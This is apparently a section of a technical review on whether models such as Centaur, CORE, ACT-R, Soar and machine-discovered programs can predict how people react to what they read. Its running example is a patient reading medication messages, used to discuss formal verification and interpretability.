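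Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the input in three ways on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted the original human choices better than the specialist models on all four tasks when only the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two tasks when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding inferred that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not understand instructions.

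The order to answer "J" is a weaker test than it appears, because the rest of the transcript still showed a participant pressing other keys. A good forecaster would predict that this person would keep disobeying the order. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text on every task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that four tasks were too few to refute the research program but enough to shift the burden of proof. The Centaur team had not replied to Live Science by publication.

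The fullest answer so far comes from outside their team. For *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Oh and Gobet trained their own models on Psych-101 and removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments in stages. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − score on the altered text) / (ln k − score on the original text)

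where k is the number of options and ln k is the score of a random guesser. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than chance.

| What the model received | R, averaged over experiments |
|---|---|
| Complete transcript | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Specific stimuli and feedback replaced by vague words such as "some points" | −0.12 |
| Choice history and a list of the allowed keys | −0.26 |

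Liu and Ding's finding about instructions held up, but the wider claim that choice history is enough did not. Xie and Zhu's result reappeared on the two sequential tasks they had examined, but not in the average over all 27 experiments. Part of the collapse in Oh and Gobet's test may be due to the odd input, since "some points" is unlike anything in the training data. Still, their models clearly depend on what participants saw and on the feedback they got. This is partly reassuring for a reader model, but the instructions, which are written in connected prose, accounted for only about an eighth of the total loss, while the content of the stimuli and feedback accounted for three quarters.

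### Prediction without a mechanism

Psychologists who build theories have a different complaint that better forecasts would not settle. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, welcome Psych-101 as a resource but object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple manipulations or absurd instructions. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that every serious theory of memory rules out people remembering long lists better than short ones, or memories growing more available with time. Centaur could learn either pattern if the data contained it.

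This dispute about explanation matters even to an engineer who only wants accurate forecasts, because a set-valued model is useful only if it excludes some reactions. If a network could have learned any pattern, only its training data gives us a reason to exclude a strange reaction to a new message. Orr and colleagues recommend using Centaur where safety and reliability are not critical, or where conditions are stable and nobody needs to extrapolate. An assistant that writes new messages to frightened patients fits neither case, since safety is critical and predicting reactions to new messages requires extrapolation.

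In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the human mechanism Centaur lacks. They listed four features that learning theory requires of someone doing the two-step task: learning after each outcome, planning with a map of the task, holding information between the two steps, and having a limited memory. They credited Centaur only with holding information between the steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, it received 0.96 for matching human performance and 0.17 for matching human structure. The exact scores depend on how the features are weighted, but the gap remained when they varied the weights by 30%.

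Da Pelo and colleagues also argued that general-purpose models could match Centaur without fine-tuning. Given a document about the task's reward structure, five such models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on the two-step task, against 0.51 for Centaur (lower is better). This is weaker evidence against Centaur than the scores suggest. The researchers estimated the general-purpose models' probabilities by repeated sampling, whereas Centaur's come directly from the network, and they caution against a strict comparison. Most of the models' success also came from the document. When information about the current trial's reward was withheld, two of the models rose to 0.669 and 0.688, barely better than a coin toss.

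### Smaller and newer models

Fine-tuning matters much more than size on familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. Eight that they compared closely scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on new participants, and their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur scored 0.524. Fine-tuning improved the eight models' scores by 0.188 on average, while increasing size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters improved scores by only 0.019.

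On 18 experiments outside the training data, the same eight models' scores spread out, from 0.788 for the best to 1.033 for the worst. A 14-billion-parameter model not trained on psychology experiments scored 0.869, and only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat it. A developer who wants to simulate reactions to new messages should therefore care about the size of the base model and the variety of the training experiments. Adding participants to the same experiments brought diminishing returns.

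The new experiments came from Psych-201, a successor dataset with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) presents the dataset and reports that "base" models, which have learned only to continue text, predict people better than the same models after training as assistants. The loss was small on average, but it grew from one generation of Alibaba's Qwen models to the next and was largest in reasoning and the psychology of language. Adding a participant's age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers to the prompt made almost no difference to individual forecasts, in line with the weak results for digital twins. Centaur did predict people better than its base model in experiments it had not seen, with an average effect of 0.28 standard deviations, so the benefits of fine-tuning on human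 behavior can carry over to new tasks.

Two of Centaur's makers, Binz and Schulz, have since tried a very different design. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) describes CORE, a model with only 452,608 parameters that consists entirely of memory. It converts a transcript into speech sounds and processes them one at a time. At each step, it predicts the current input from what it has stored, then writes only the prediction error into memory, while older contents fade at a rate that depends on the context. Six such memories are stacked, and the last produces a probability for each key.

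CORE predicted choices in new sessions better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. Based on the totals that Binz and Schulz report, its average score was about 0.44 per choice, against 0.65 for Centaur. The comparison was uneven because they had fitted CORE to other sessions of the same experiments and do not report doing the same for Centaur. More importantly, they also ran CORE alone on simulated versions of the experiments and checked for 67 effects that the original studies had found in people. CORE reproduced 50 of them, including all 11 concerning exploration, a kind of behavior on which Centaur had done poorly.

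CORE did worst on language and social judgment, reproducing 7 of 12 effects. One of its failures was a framing effect, in which people judge the same moral dilemma differently when the wording changes. Binz and Schulz attribute much of this weakness to missing background knowledge, since the only text CORE has seen is transcripts of experiments. A reader who doesn't know what a muscle or a side effect is cannot be alarmed by a message about muscle pain. CORE's makers also concede that its short list of principles is interpretable but its computations are not, because training determines what each memory stores and when it forgets.

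Other teams have looked for more relevant data. Oh and Gobet mention Socrates, which was trained on large social science surveys with demographic details; Be.FM, which draws on the behavioral science literature; and HumanLLM, which was trained on social media. Socrates predicted individuals better when it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers from different demographic groups than when it was trained by simple imitation. Surveys and social media are closer than slot machines to situations where people respond to what they read.

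### How much of the data is about reading?

Psych-101 is less relevant to readers than its all-text format suggests. In many of the experiments, the participants looked at colors, shapes or slot machines, and the researchers added the words later. Orr and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people respond the same way to the text versions. In one experiment, people had to press a key quickly when they saw one color and do nothing when they saw another, which is a different task from reading the sentence "You see colour1".

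Binz and colleagues describe Psych-101 as focused largely on learning and decision-making, and in 2025 they listed the psychology of language and social psychology among the fields still to be added. Some of their tests on new material used ordinary sentences. One used logical reasoning problems based on the Law School Admission Test, which measures how well people reason. Another used brain scans of five people who read 1,000 six-word sentences, and fine-tuning very slightly improved the prediction of their brain activity. Neither test measured whether reading a text changes what people believe, plan or do.

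Psych-201 comes closer, with sources that include studies of moral dilemmas, consumer choices and training people to recognize phishing emails. The phishing training resembles the medicine example in one respect, because a person reads a message from a stranger and decides whether to trust it. Much of the new language material involves simpler tasks, such as deciding whether "seaplane" is a real word. Binz and Schulz add that the experiments behind CORE typically last less than an hour, so they don't record what people remember weeks later. A patient, however, may read the assistant's twenty messages over a month and stop taking the tablets some time after the last one.

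## Can cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar model readers?

A cognitive architecture is a hand-built program with fixed mechanisms for memory, attention and decision-making. Unlike Centaur, it rules out most patterns of remembering and forgetting from the start. To model a task, a researcher adds facts and if-then rules, which a psychologist can read and dispute one by one. Architectures are therefore the most developed candidates for a Level 3 reader model, one that human experts have fully audited.

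ACT-R and Soar are the oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) traces many of their differences to their developers' aims. ACT-R's developers mainly wanted to model human behavior, while Soar's, who include Laird, mainly wanted to build capable AI agents, though researchers have used each architecture for both purposes.

### ACT-R: buffers, rules and memory

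ACT-R stores facts in declarative memory as "chunks", small records with labeled slots. A chunk for a warning might have slots for the drug, the side effect and the recommended action. A chunk doesn't influence behavior until the program retrieves it into a buffer. ACT-R has only a few buffers, and each holds one chunk. One buffer holds the current goal, another holds the latest result from memory, and others connect to vision and movement.

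In ACT-R, behavior comes from production rules. A rule's conditions test what is in the buffers, and its actions change the buffers or send a request to memory or the motor system. For example, if the goal is to decide whether to take tonight's tablet and memory has returned a warning against stopping the medication, a rule might change the goal to phoning the pharmacist. When several rules match, ACT-R favors the one with the highest utility, a number that depends on past rewards. Each step takes about 50 milliseconds of simulated time.

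Whether memory returns a chunk depends on the chunk's activation, which rises with use and falls with time. Its base level is

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

where t₁ to tₙ are the times in seconds since each past use, and d is the decay rate. Lewis and Vasishth (2005), in *An Activation-Based Model of Sentence Processing as Skilled Memory Retrieval*, set d to 0.5, as nearly all ACT-R models do. The total activation, A, adds a boost from cues in the goal buffer, and a cue that fits many chunks gives each of them less. A handout on ACT-R models of language, *Quantitative comparison for generative theories* (2018), gives the probability of retrieval as

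P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

where τ is a threshold and s is the amount of noise.

Suppose the worried patient read "Don't stop these tablets without calling your doctor" 100 seconds ago and again 10 seconds ago, and that no cues help. The two terms are 100^(−0.5) = 0.1 and 10^(−0.5) ≈ 0.316, and the logarithm of their sum, 0.416, is about −0.88. With a threshold of −1 and noise of 0.25, the chance of recalling the warning is about 62%. Without the earlier reading, it would be about 35%. These equations are a small piece of a formal reader model, since they turn part of the reader's state, the times of past readings, into the probability of what happens next.

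### Soar: decisions, impasses and new rules

Soar chooses among operators, which are either actions in the world or steps of reasoning. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a decision cycle that begins with input from the senses and memory. Rules then fire in parallel to interpret the situation, propose operators and evaluate them. A fixed procedure compares the evaluations and selects one operator, more rules apply it, and Soar sends any commands to the motor system. For example, after a simulated patient reads a message about muscle pain, its rules might propose taking the tablet, skipping it or calling the pharmacist.

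Soar reaches an impasse if its rules propose no operator, propose several that tie or conflict, or can't immediately carry out the one selected. It then opens a substate, a separate workspace where it can search its memory or simulate the outcome of each option. If the simulated patient imagines a week of pain and comes to prefer skipping the tablet, that preference breaks the tie. A process called chunking then identifies which facts in the original situation led to the preference and makes them the conditions of a new rule. The next time those facts hold, the rule produces the same preference without deliberation.

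Soar is in some ways too capable to be a realistic reader. Its working memory has no size limit, so it is less likely to reproduce the limits of human short-term memory. It can also use a new rule after learning it once. Laird reports that modeling human learning closely required changing the architecture so that Soar had to learn a rule several times before using it.

### From eye movements to inferences

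Lewis and Vasishth used ACT-R to model how people work out the grammar of a sentence. For each word, their program retrieves a dictionary entry, uses cues to retrieve the earlier phrase the word belongs to, and attaches the word to that phrase. In "The tablets that the nurse gave the patient cause drowsiness", a reader who reaches "cause" has to retrieve "tablets". Retrieval is slower because time has passed since "tablets" and because "nurse" and "patient" compete with it.

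Lewis and Vasishth's model accounted for 76% to 91% of the variation in reading times in five data sets, using a single adjustable number that scaled the retrieval times and stayed the same throughout. But they set the noise in retrieval to zero, so the fits concern typical reading times and not the spread among readers. Dotlačil (2021), in *Parsing as a Cue-Based Retrieval Model*, has since tested an ACT-R parser on eye-tracking data and a larger reading corpus. The theory of retrieval is still changing. Yadav argues in a dissertation that it must also allow for random distortion of what people remember and for cues that differ in weight.

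E-Z Reader, which Reichle and colleagues introduced in 1998, models eye movements during reading. An early stage of recognizing a word starts planning the next eye movement, and a later stage moves attention to the next word. Both stages are faster for common or predictable words, so the model can reproduce average fixation times and readers' tendency to skip words like "the". It would predict that a patient looks longer at "rhabdomyolysis", a rare form of muscle damage, than at "pain", but it would not predict which word frightens the patient more.

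Kintsch's construction-integration model, published in 1988, comes closer to modeling how readers understand meaning. In the construction phase, rules turn the text into a network of simple statements and add associated knowledge, much of it irrelevant. In the integration phase, the program spreads activation through the network by repeatedly multiplying the list of activations by a table of connection strengths and rescaling the result until the values settle. Well-connected ideas stay active while the rest fade. For example, if a patient went running yesterday, a message about muscle pain might activate "exercise" more than "drug damage". The model therefore includes background knowledge, but someone has to supply it. Kintsch built the networks in his early examples by hand and later estimated some connections from statistics about how words occur together.

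The most relevant recent test is *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (Liu and Demberg, 2026), which models what readers infer when a character in a short story mentions something too obvious to need saying, such as that Mary ate at a restaurant. Some readers conclude that Mary doesn't usually eat when she goes to restaurants. The model first tries a literal interpretation, penalizes it for being uninformative, and then searches for an explanation until it finds one or runs out of persistence. Liu and Demberg set each simulated reader's persistence from the real person's score on a pattern-recognition test, and used separate ratings and language-model estimates to set the differences between stories.

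With the same settings for every reader, the model correctly predicted whether they drew the inference in 51.8% of 1,056 responses. Letting persistence vary between readers raised this to 56.4%, and adding differences between stories raised it to 57.3%. Readers drew the inference in 56.7% of responses, so always predicting it would have been almost as accurate as the full model. But the full model identified 44% of the literal readings, all of which would have been missed by always predicting an inference.

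### Belief and emotion

Liu and Demberg say that their model cannot reject an explanation that fits the sentence but seems implausible. Some of their participants rejected such explanations, as does a patient who notices a reassuring suggestion and dismisses it. ACT-R's memory equations can't provide this ability, because activation estimates how likely a memory is to be needed, not how likely it is to be true. Reading a false claim ten times makes it easy to recall, even for someone who never believed it. A modeler can write rules about trust, but the architecture doesn't determine what those rules should be.

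ACT-R and Soar also mostly leave out emotion. Laird lists stress, arousal, fatigue and the automatic judgments thought to precede emotion as possible additions to both. ACT-R researchers have modeled fatigue, and an experimental version of Soar used such judgments as a source of reward. *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (2025) proposes that surprise, nervousness and relief correspond to stages in meeting and resolving an impasse, and that Soar needs only a module to recognize the pattern. Such a module could label a simulated patient as nervous, but the medicine example also requires predicting what a nervous person does with the tablets.

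### What researchers have proved

ACT-R long had no mathematical definition. An outsider's tutorial, *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), found its description scattered over many articles and books, with important parts changing between sources without explanation. In 2014 Albrecht and Westphal published an abstract formal semantics, a mathematical account of what a program can do. In their semantics, a cognitive state consists of the time and the contents of each buffer. One state can follow another if a rule's conditions hold in the first and its actions lead to the second.

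Gall and Frühwirth gave another formal account of ACT-R's core features in *A Formal Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*. They then translated ACT-R into a logic-based programming language in *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017). The translation is sound and complete, so a translated model can do exactly what the original can. They used it to test whether a model's result can depend on which of several competing rules fires first.

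Langenfeld, Westphal and colleagues (2018), in *But does it really do that?*, checked a model of how people reason about the positions of objects. They translated its rules into logical formulas for an automatic solver. The solver proved that the model could not get stuck during its first six steps. It also checked all 16 combinations of two opening statements and found one that left the wrong picture in memory, probably because of a copy-and-paste error that the modelers had missed. In a third test, the solver looked for a decay rate and threshold that would let the model finish in time. A safety proof would instead have to show that the result holds for every plausible value.

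The method can handle larger models. In *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*, Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2019) represented ACT-R as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. They tested the method on a model that adds numbers by counting. With 1,000 facts in memory and 999 counting steps, checking every possible run took just over four minutes on a laptop. The spatial reasoning model, with about 40 rules, took 0.146 seconds. In *A framework for the formal operational description of ACT-R* (2020), they proposed a general way to formalize the architecture.

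When several chunks match a request, the automaton may return any of them, and the checker examines every case. This is a working set-valued model, but it assumes that a request always succeeds if a matching chunk exists, so a simulated patient could never forget the warning about stopping. Langenfeld and colleagues note that a small change would allow occasional forgetting. Without probabilities, though, the worst case would be a patient who forgets every warning. Activation could supply those probabilities, but Langenfeld and colleagues left it to future work.

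*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) describes an automatic translation of Soar rules into input for nuXmv, a program that checks whether a system can ever violate a stated property. The team studied a Soar agent that acted as co-pilot for an air taxi, running 50 queries about two scenarios, an unreliable position sensor and an aborted landing. Together with an analysis of the overall design, the checks exposed several faults, including a missing condition that let the throttle exceed its maximum. Some faults were in the translation. One incorrectly declared variable made the checker prove properties that should have failed, which is a serious danger when a certificate is the main evidence of safety.

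These proofs represent the human pilot only through assumptions, such as that the pilot responds to every sensor alert. The team left late responses, missing responses, and agents that learn to future work. Leaving out learning matters because each rule that Soar learns changes the program that the checker examined. The ACT-R proofs have a similar limit. Langenfeld and colleagues want a cognitive model to implement its psychological theory correctly and to predict experimental data, but their proofs address only the implementation.

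### Choices behind the readable rules

The results of the memory equations can depend heavily on the retrieval threshold, which the modeler chooses. It can be any number and is zero by default, according to the web page *Run ACT-R Simulation*. The table gives results for the example of the twice-read warning at other thresholds, with the noise still at 0.25.

| Threshold | Chance of recall 10 seconds after the second reading | Chance of recall one day after it |
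|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | below 0.01% |
| −1 | 62% | below 0.01% |
| −2 | 99% | below 0.01% |
| −5 | nearly 100% | 51% |

If psychologists knew only that the threshold lies between −2 and 0, the chance of recall after 10 seconds could be anywhere from 3% to 99%. A verifier would have to assume 3%, because the danger is that the reader forgets the warning. Experiments can narrow the range, but a threshold that fits memory over seconds may fit memory over days very badly.

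The modeler also decides what counts as one chunk. Lewis and Vasishth acknowledge that a limit of one chunk per buffer means nothing if a chunk can contain any amount of information. For grammar, they adopt the convention that two items and a new relation between them can't all fit in a single chunk. Someone modeling a patient's beliefs about a medicine would need a similar convention but would have much less research to guide the choice.

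Cognitive architectures are still easier to inspect than learned simulators. A critic can find the retrieval threshold in an ACT-R model, change it and see what follows, whereas Centaur has no single number for forgetting. But inspection shows only what the modeler assumed, and an expert who reads every rule may still not know whether patients follow it. Traditional architectures also have limited scalability, which *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling* (2026) attributes to the expert labor needed to define each unit of knowledge in code.

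### Knowledge from language models

Language models can reduce that labor, and some recent hybrids use them to write the rules. *NL2CA* (2025) describes a system that turns people's descriptions of their experience into logical formulas and then into production rules, with tests in simulated driving. *NL2GenSym* (2025) applies a similar idea to Soar. These hybrids keep much of the architectures' inspectability, because the rules are fixed before the simulation starts and experts can read and check them. But there may still be more rules than anyone will read, and a plausible rule about frightened patients may be only a stereotype from the training data. Machine learning could instead look for rules in records of what people do, which would at least tie the rules to behavior.

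Liu and Demberg kept their rules and used language models for background knowledge. GPT-5.2 generated five explanations for each story, such as "Mary usually only has a drink", and 20 paraphrases of each explanation. An older model, GPT-J, measured how surprising each paraphrase was in context, and the researchers converted the lowest value into a utility for ACT-R. With explanations from GPT-5.2 alone, accuracy was 57.0%, and adding explanations from people barely changed it. Anyone can read the explanations and their utilities, but the reasons for the utilities are hidden inside GPT-J. Liu and Demberg add that this method doesn't account for people who fail to think of an explanation.

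*CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system built on Soar, queries a language model while it runs. When Soar reaches an impasse, it sends the language model a description of the problem, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. A verifier can't check that rule before the program runs, though researchers can read it afterward. According to Laird's introduction to Soar, chunking also requires decisions in the substate to be deterministic. A language model that samples its answers may respond differently to the same problem the next time, so Soar could make a permanent rule out of a chance result.

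*COGENT* (2026), which presents a modular architecture for simulating software users, also aims for inspectable interactions among cognitive processes. ACT-R's rules work on chunks, and an assistant can write sentences that no modeler has seen, so a reader model needs a component that converts English into chunks. This first step may be the hardest part of the model to inspect. If a language model does the conversion, a verifier could limit its output to a fixed list of claims and check the rules for every claim on the list. But without a guarantee about the language model, the verifier would have to assume that "call your doctor before stopping" might enter the simulated patient's memory as "stop".

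## Can machine learning find readable models of human behavior in data?

Several research groups use computers to search records of human behavior for a model that predicts about as well as a large neural network and is short enough for a person to read and check. They want a model that is readable, like ACT-R's rules, and learned from people's choices, like Centaur. ACT-R's rules may be wrong about people, and nobody can read Centaur. A search for models of people reading text would be a Level 2 source of world models, and its best results could reach Level 3 if experts audited them. So far, researchers have mostly tried these searches on simple choices, such as which slot machine to play.

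### Networks with limits built in

One approach fixes the outline of a theory and lets a neural network fill in the rest. A psychologist might assume, for example, that people value a gamble by adding up its possible payoffs:

V = w(p₁)u(x₁) + w(p₂)u(x₂) + …

Here u(x) is how much a payoff x matters to the person, and w(p) is how much weight they give to a probability p. Theorists traditionally choose formulas for u and w by hand. In 2021 Peterson and colleagues trained networks to learn these curves from people's choices in about 13,000 problems involving risk, then relaxed the theory's assumptions in stages to see which changes improved the predictions. According to Oh and Gobet's summary, a network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It rediscovered the S-shaped curve for u from prospect theory, a leading account of risky choice, and showed that the value people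 give a gamble also depends on its context. The learned curves can be plotted and compared with the theory. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* combines theory and learned functions in a similar way to model how people learn from rewards.

Another way to make a network readable is to make it tiny. A recurrent neural network carries one number per unit from each trial to the next. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks with as few as one unit on the choices of individual monkeys, rats, mice and people in six reward-learning tasks. A one-unit network's behavior fits on a single graph, which shows how much each possible outcome changes the network's preference between two options, given its current preference.

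In the animal tasks, networks with one to four units predicted choices better than more than 30 hand-made models and about as well as larger networks. Ji-An and colleagues also found new rules in these small networks. In standard formulas, an option that gives no reward loses value until it reaches zero. In the network fitted to one monkey, such an option's value moved toward the other option's value instead. When the researchers added this rule to a standard formula, the formula predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

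Fitting human behavior required larger networks. Those with 5 to 20 units fit best, although networks with two to four units still beat hand-made models with the same number of variables. The networks also needed a lot of data, 500 to 3,000 trials per animal, to overtake the hand-made models. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this to 350 in one mouse task by training a large network on all the animals and a tiny one to imitate its predictions for a single animal. The human participants, roughly 900 to 2,000 per task, made 150 to 200 choices each, whereas a patient may decide to stop a medicine only once.

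Disentangled recurrent networks can start out larger. Their internal variables communicate through noisy channels, and training penalizes the network for sending information through them. This closes channels that don't improve predictions, ideally leaving a few variables with separate roles. In tests on artificial players with known learning rules, these networks recovered the players' variables and how they changed. They also predicted rats' choices between two options about as well as the best hand-made model. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) objects that methods like these often depend on a structure chosen in advance, which limits what they can discover. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* describes SPICE, which also begins with recurrent networks but produces short equations.

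### Programs written by language models

A language model can also write the whole behavioral model as computer code. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) does this with CogFunSearch, an evolutionary search method. A language model rewrites existing programs, the system scores each new version on how well it predicts real choices, and the better versions become the starting points for the next round. On a reward-learning task performed by three species, the resulting programs predicted choices better than the best hand-made model for each species.

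The same group's successor, DataDIVER, addresses program length as well as accuracy. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) first evolved programs for accuracy alone, then asked the language model to simplify them without letting accuracy fall below a set minimum. Across five datasets, the most accurate programs predicted about as well as recurrent networks. When people chose among four options, these programs gave the actual choice a probability that was on average 5.8 percentage points higher than the hand-made model did, but 0.9 points lower than the best network did.

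These programs were also very hard to read. By a standard estimate, they took about 13 times as much effort to understand as the hand-made models. The simplest versions took about 60% as much effort as the hand-made models and kept at least half of the gain in accuracy. Kasenberg and colleagues could easily understand these but often could not fully understand the versions that kept 90% of the gain. An auditor of a safety proof would therefore have to choose between a program they can check and one that predicts better.

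The human programs did lead to a surprising prediction that a good reward several trials ago should encourage switching. In most of the literature, a good reward makes a person more likely to repeat a choice for several trials. In these programs, the latest reward completely replaces the chosen option's old value, while the values of the other options drift toward the recent average reward. An earlier good reward therefore raises the values of the alternatives but no longer affects the value of the current choice. Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the data and found this pattern.

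*Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) presents a quicker method called GeCCo. A language model receives a description of the task, some participants' choices and a template, and writes three candidate programs. Ordinary software fits each program's adjustable numbers to other participants' data. The language model then receives the best program so far and tries again, for ten rounds in all.

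The table compares the best programs with hand-made models and Centaur on two measures, misfit and BIC. Lower is better for both. Misfit is the total negative log-likelihood of a participant's choices, and BIC is twice the misfit plus a penalty for each adjustable number.

| Task | Hand-made model, BIC | GeCCo program, BIC | GeCCo program, misfit | Centaur, misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two products | 52.0 | 39.4 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
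| Learning from rewards | 85.2 | 78.0 | 26.2 | 53.6 |
| Planning two steps ahead | 437.4 | 432.5 | 214.1 | 206.0 |
| Learning with a memory load | 275.2 | 267.3 | 120.7 | 127.4 |

The differences in the planning task were too small to be statistically reliable. The comparison with Centaur probably favors the programs, because calculating BIC involves fitting a program's parameters to the same choices it is scored on, while Centaur's parameters stay fixed. Kasenberg and colleagues say that earlier, simpler searches with language models had not matched neural networks at predicting how people and animals learn.

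The program for the first task is short enough to explain in full. Participants saw which of four experts recommended product A and which recommended product B, along with each expert's validity, a measure of how reliable the expert is. The validities were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The program is equivalent to

V(A) = v₁a₁ + v₂d a₂ + v₃d² a₃ + v₄d³ a₄

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(V(A) − V(B))))

where vᵢ is expert i's validity, aᵢ is 1 if that expert recommends A and 0 otherwise, and τ is how consistently the person picks the higher-valued product. The discount d determines how fast the person's attention falls from one expert to the next. If d is 0.4, the four experts' weights are 0.90, 0.32, 0.11 and 0.04. The first expert outweighs the other three combined, so the person in effect follows the best expert. If d is 1, the weights equal the validities, and any two experts outweigh any one.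 If d is 1.14, the weights are nearly equal, and the person simply counts recommendations. Psychologists had treated these as three separate strategies, but the program makes them three settings of one number. The best hand-made model could do the same only with four adjustable weights.

### Using Centaur to find what a readable model misses

When a readable model predicts a choice badly, the choice may be random or the model may lack a rule. Scientific regret minimization uses a more accurate black box to tell these cases apart. For each choice, researchers subtract the readable model's log-probability from the black box's. A large difference means the choice was predictable and the readable model missed it. Researchers look for what such choices have in common and revise the model. The method normally requires a large dataset from the same experiment to train the black box, but Binz and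 colleagues used Centaur as the black box instead.

They tried it on the same two-product task, which had fewer than 100 participants. They first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to explain the participants' choices. One of its explanations was that people pick the product with more recommendations and consult the best expert only to break a tie. Written as a formula, this explanation fit the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but worse than Centaur. Its AIC, a measure similar to BIC, was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better).

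Binz and colleagues then inspected the ten choices with the largest differences. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer recommendations, but a more reliable expert had recommended it. The strict order of the two steps was therefore wrong. The researchers replaced it with a weighted average of the two strategies, giving the experts these weights:

σ × (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (1, 1, 1, 1)

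If σ is 1, the person follows the best expert, and if σ is 0, the person counts recommendations. The revised model scored 71.7, matching Centaur, and its formula fits on one line. Binz and colleagues scored the revision on the same participants whose choices had led to it, but adding a single number is unlikely to cause much overfitting.

The method can find only what the black box already predicts. Centaur was a good reference here because it had trained on other participants in the same experiment. If Centaur and a readable model of patients both gave a low probability to stopping after the ninth message, the difference between their predictions would be small, and the one patient in 500 who stops there would look like noise.

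Researchers are now automating this work. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), one AI agent receives summaries of where a language-model simulator predicts behavior better than a classic formula and suggests a missing mechanism, and another agent writes the new model. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) went further by running a whole search on Centaur's simulated choices, with no human participants. Over 25 rounds, AI agents designed experiments with pairs of products and rewrote whichever of two theories predicted Centaur's choices less accurately. On ten human experiments not used in the search, the better final theory predicted the share of people who chose each product with a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two classic strategies.

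This is a large improvement, but an error of 0.021 still means that predictions typically miss by about 14 percentage points. Jagadish and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator can be good enough to choose between two theories that make clearly different predictions. They recommend switching to human participants when the theories' predictions converge or the experiments move away from Centaur's training data.

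### From slot machines to sentences

In all these tasks, the researchers knew which inputs to give the model. A program for the product task receives eight ratings and four validities, and a program for slot machines receives the last choice and its payoff. Nobody has an equivalent list of inputs for a message about muscle pain. The list might include the stated frequency of the side effect, its seriousness, the tone, the order of the sentences and whether the message recommends calling a doctor, but two psychologists would probably write different lists.

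A formal language for describing choices and rewards covers many decision tasks, but studies of language comprehension use open-ended text. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) call this gap a bottleneck for automated discovery in *Toward an automated science of the mind*. Rmus and colleagues also leave language to future work on GeCCo and expect difficulty with high-dimensional inputs. Language models avoid the problem because they can take the text itself as input. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) contrasts them with earlier networks for risky choice, which map numbers to choices.

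As with ACT-R, a language model could do the conversion. It would rate each message on a fixed list of features, and a search could then look for a short program that predicts reactions from the ratings. But the search could only find programs that use the listed features. If the list left out sentence order, no program could represent a patient who stops reading after the first alarming line.

### Different programs, same data

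Even with an agreed list, several programs may fit the data equally well. A model is identifiable if enough data of the kind collected would distinguish it from rival models. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues warn that an automated search can produce different programs that behave identically in the experiments.

The two formulas for the product task come close to this. With the original validities, d set to 0.85 in GeCCo's program, and σ set to 0.65 in Binz and colleagues' model, both favor the same product for every possible pattern of recommendations and differ only in how strongly. But if the first expert's validity is 0.95 and the others' is 0.55, they can favor different products. When the first expert recommends A and the second and third recommend B, GeCCo's program scores A at 0.95 and B at about 0.86, so it favors A. Binz and colleagues' model uses only the experts' rank order, so it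 scores A at 1 and B at about 1.19, and favors B. Someone who had read and approved both formulas would still not know which product people would choose in this case.

Repeated searches also produce different models. *auto-psych* (2026) reports three runs of an automated search whose winning models included one based on typicality and others based on gradually accumulating evidence. The winning models did at least as well as the starting theories on data from the other runs, so they were not merely fitting noise. Better experiments can sometimes show which model is better. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), a search with human participants ended with two theories whose errors clearly differed, at 0.010 and 0.048.

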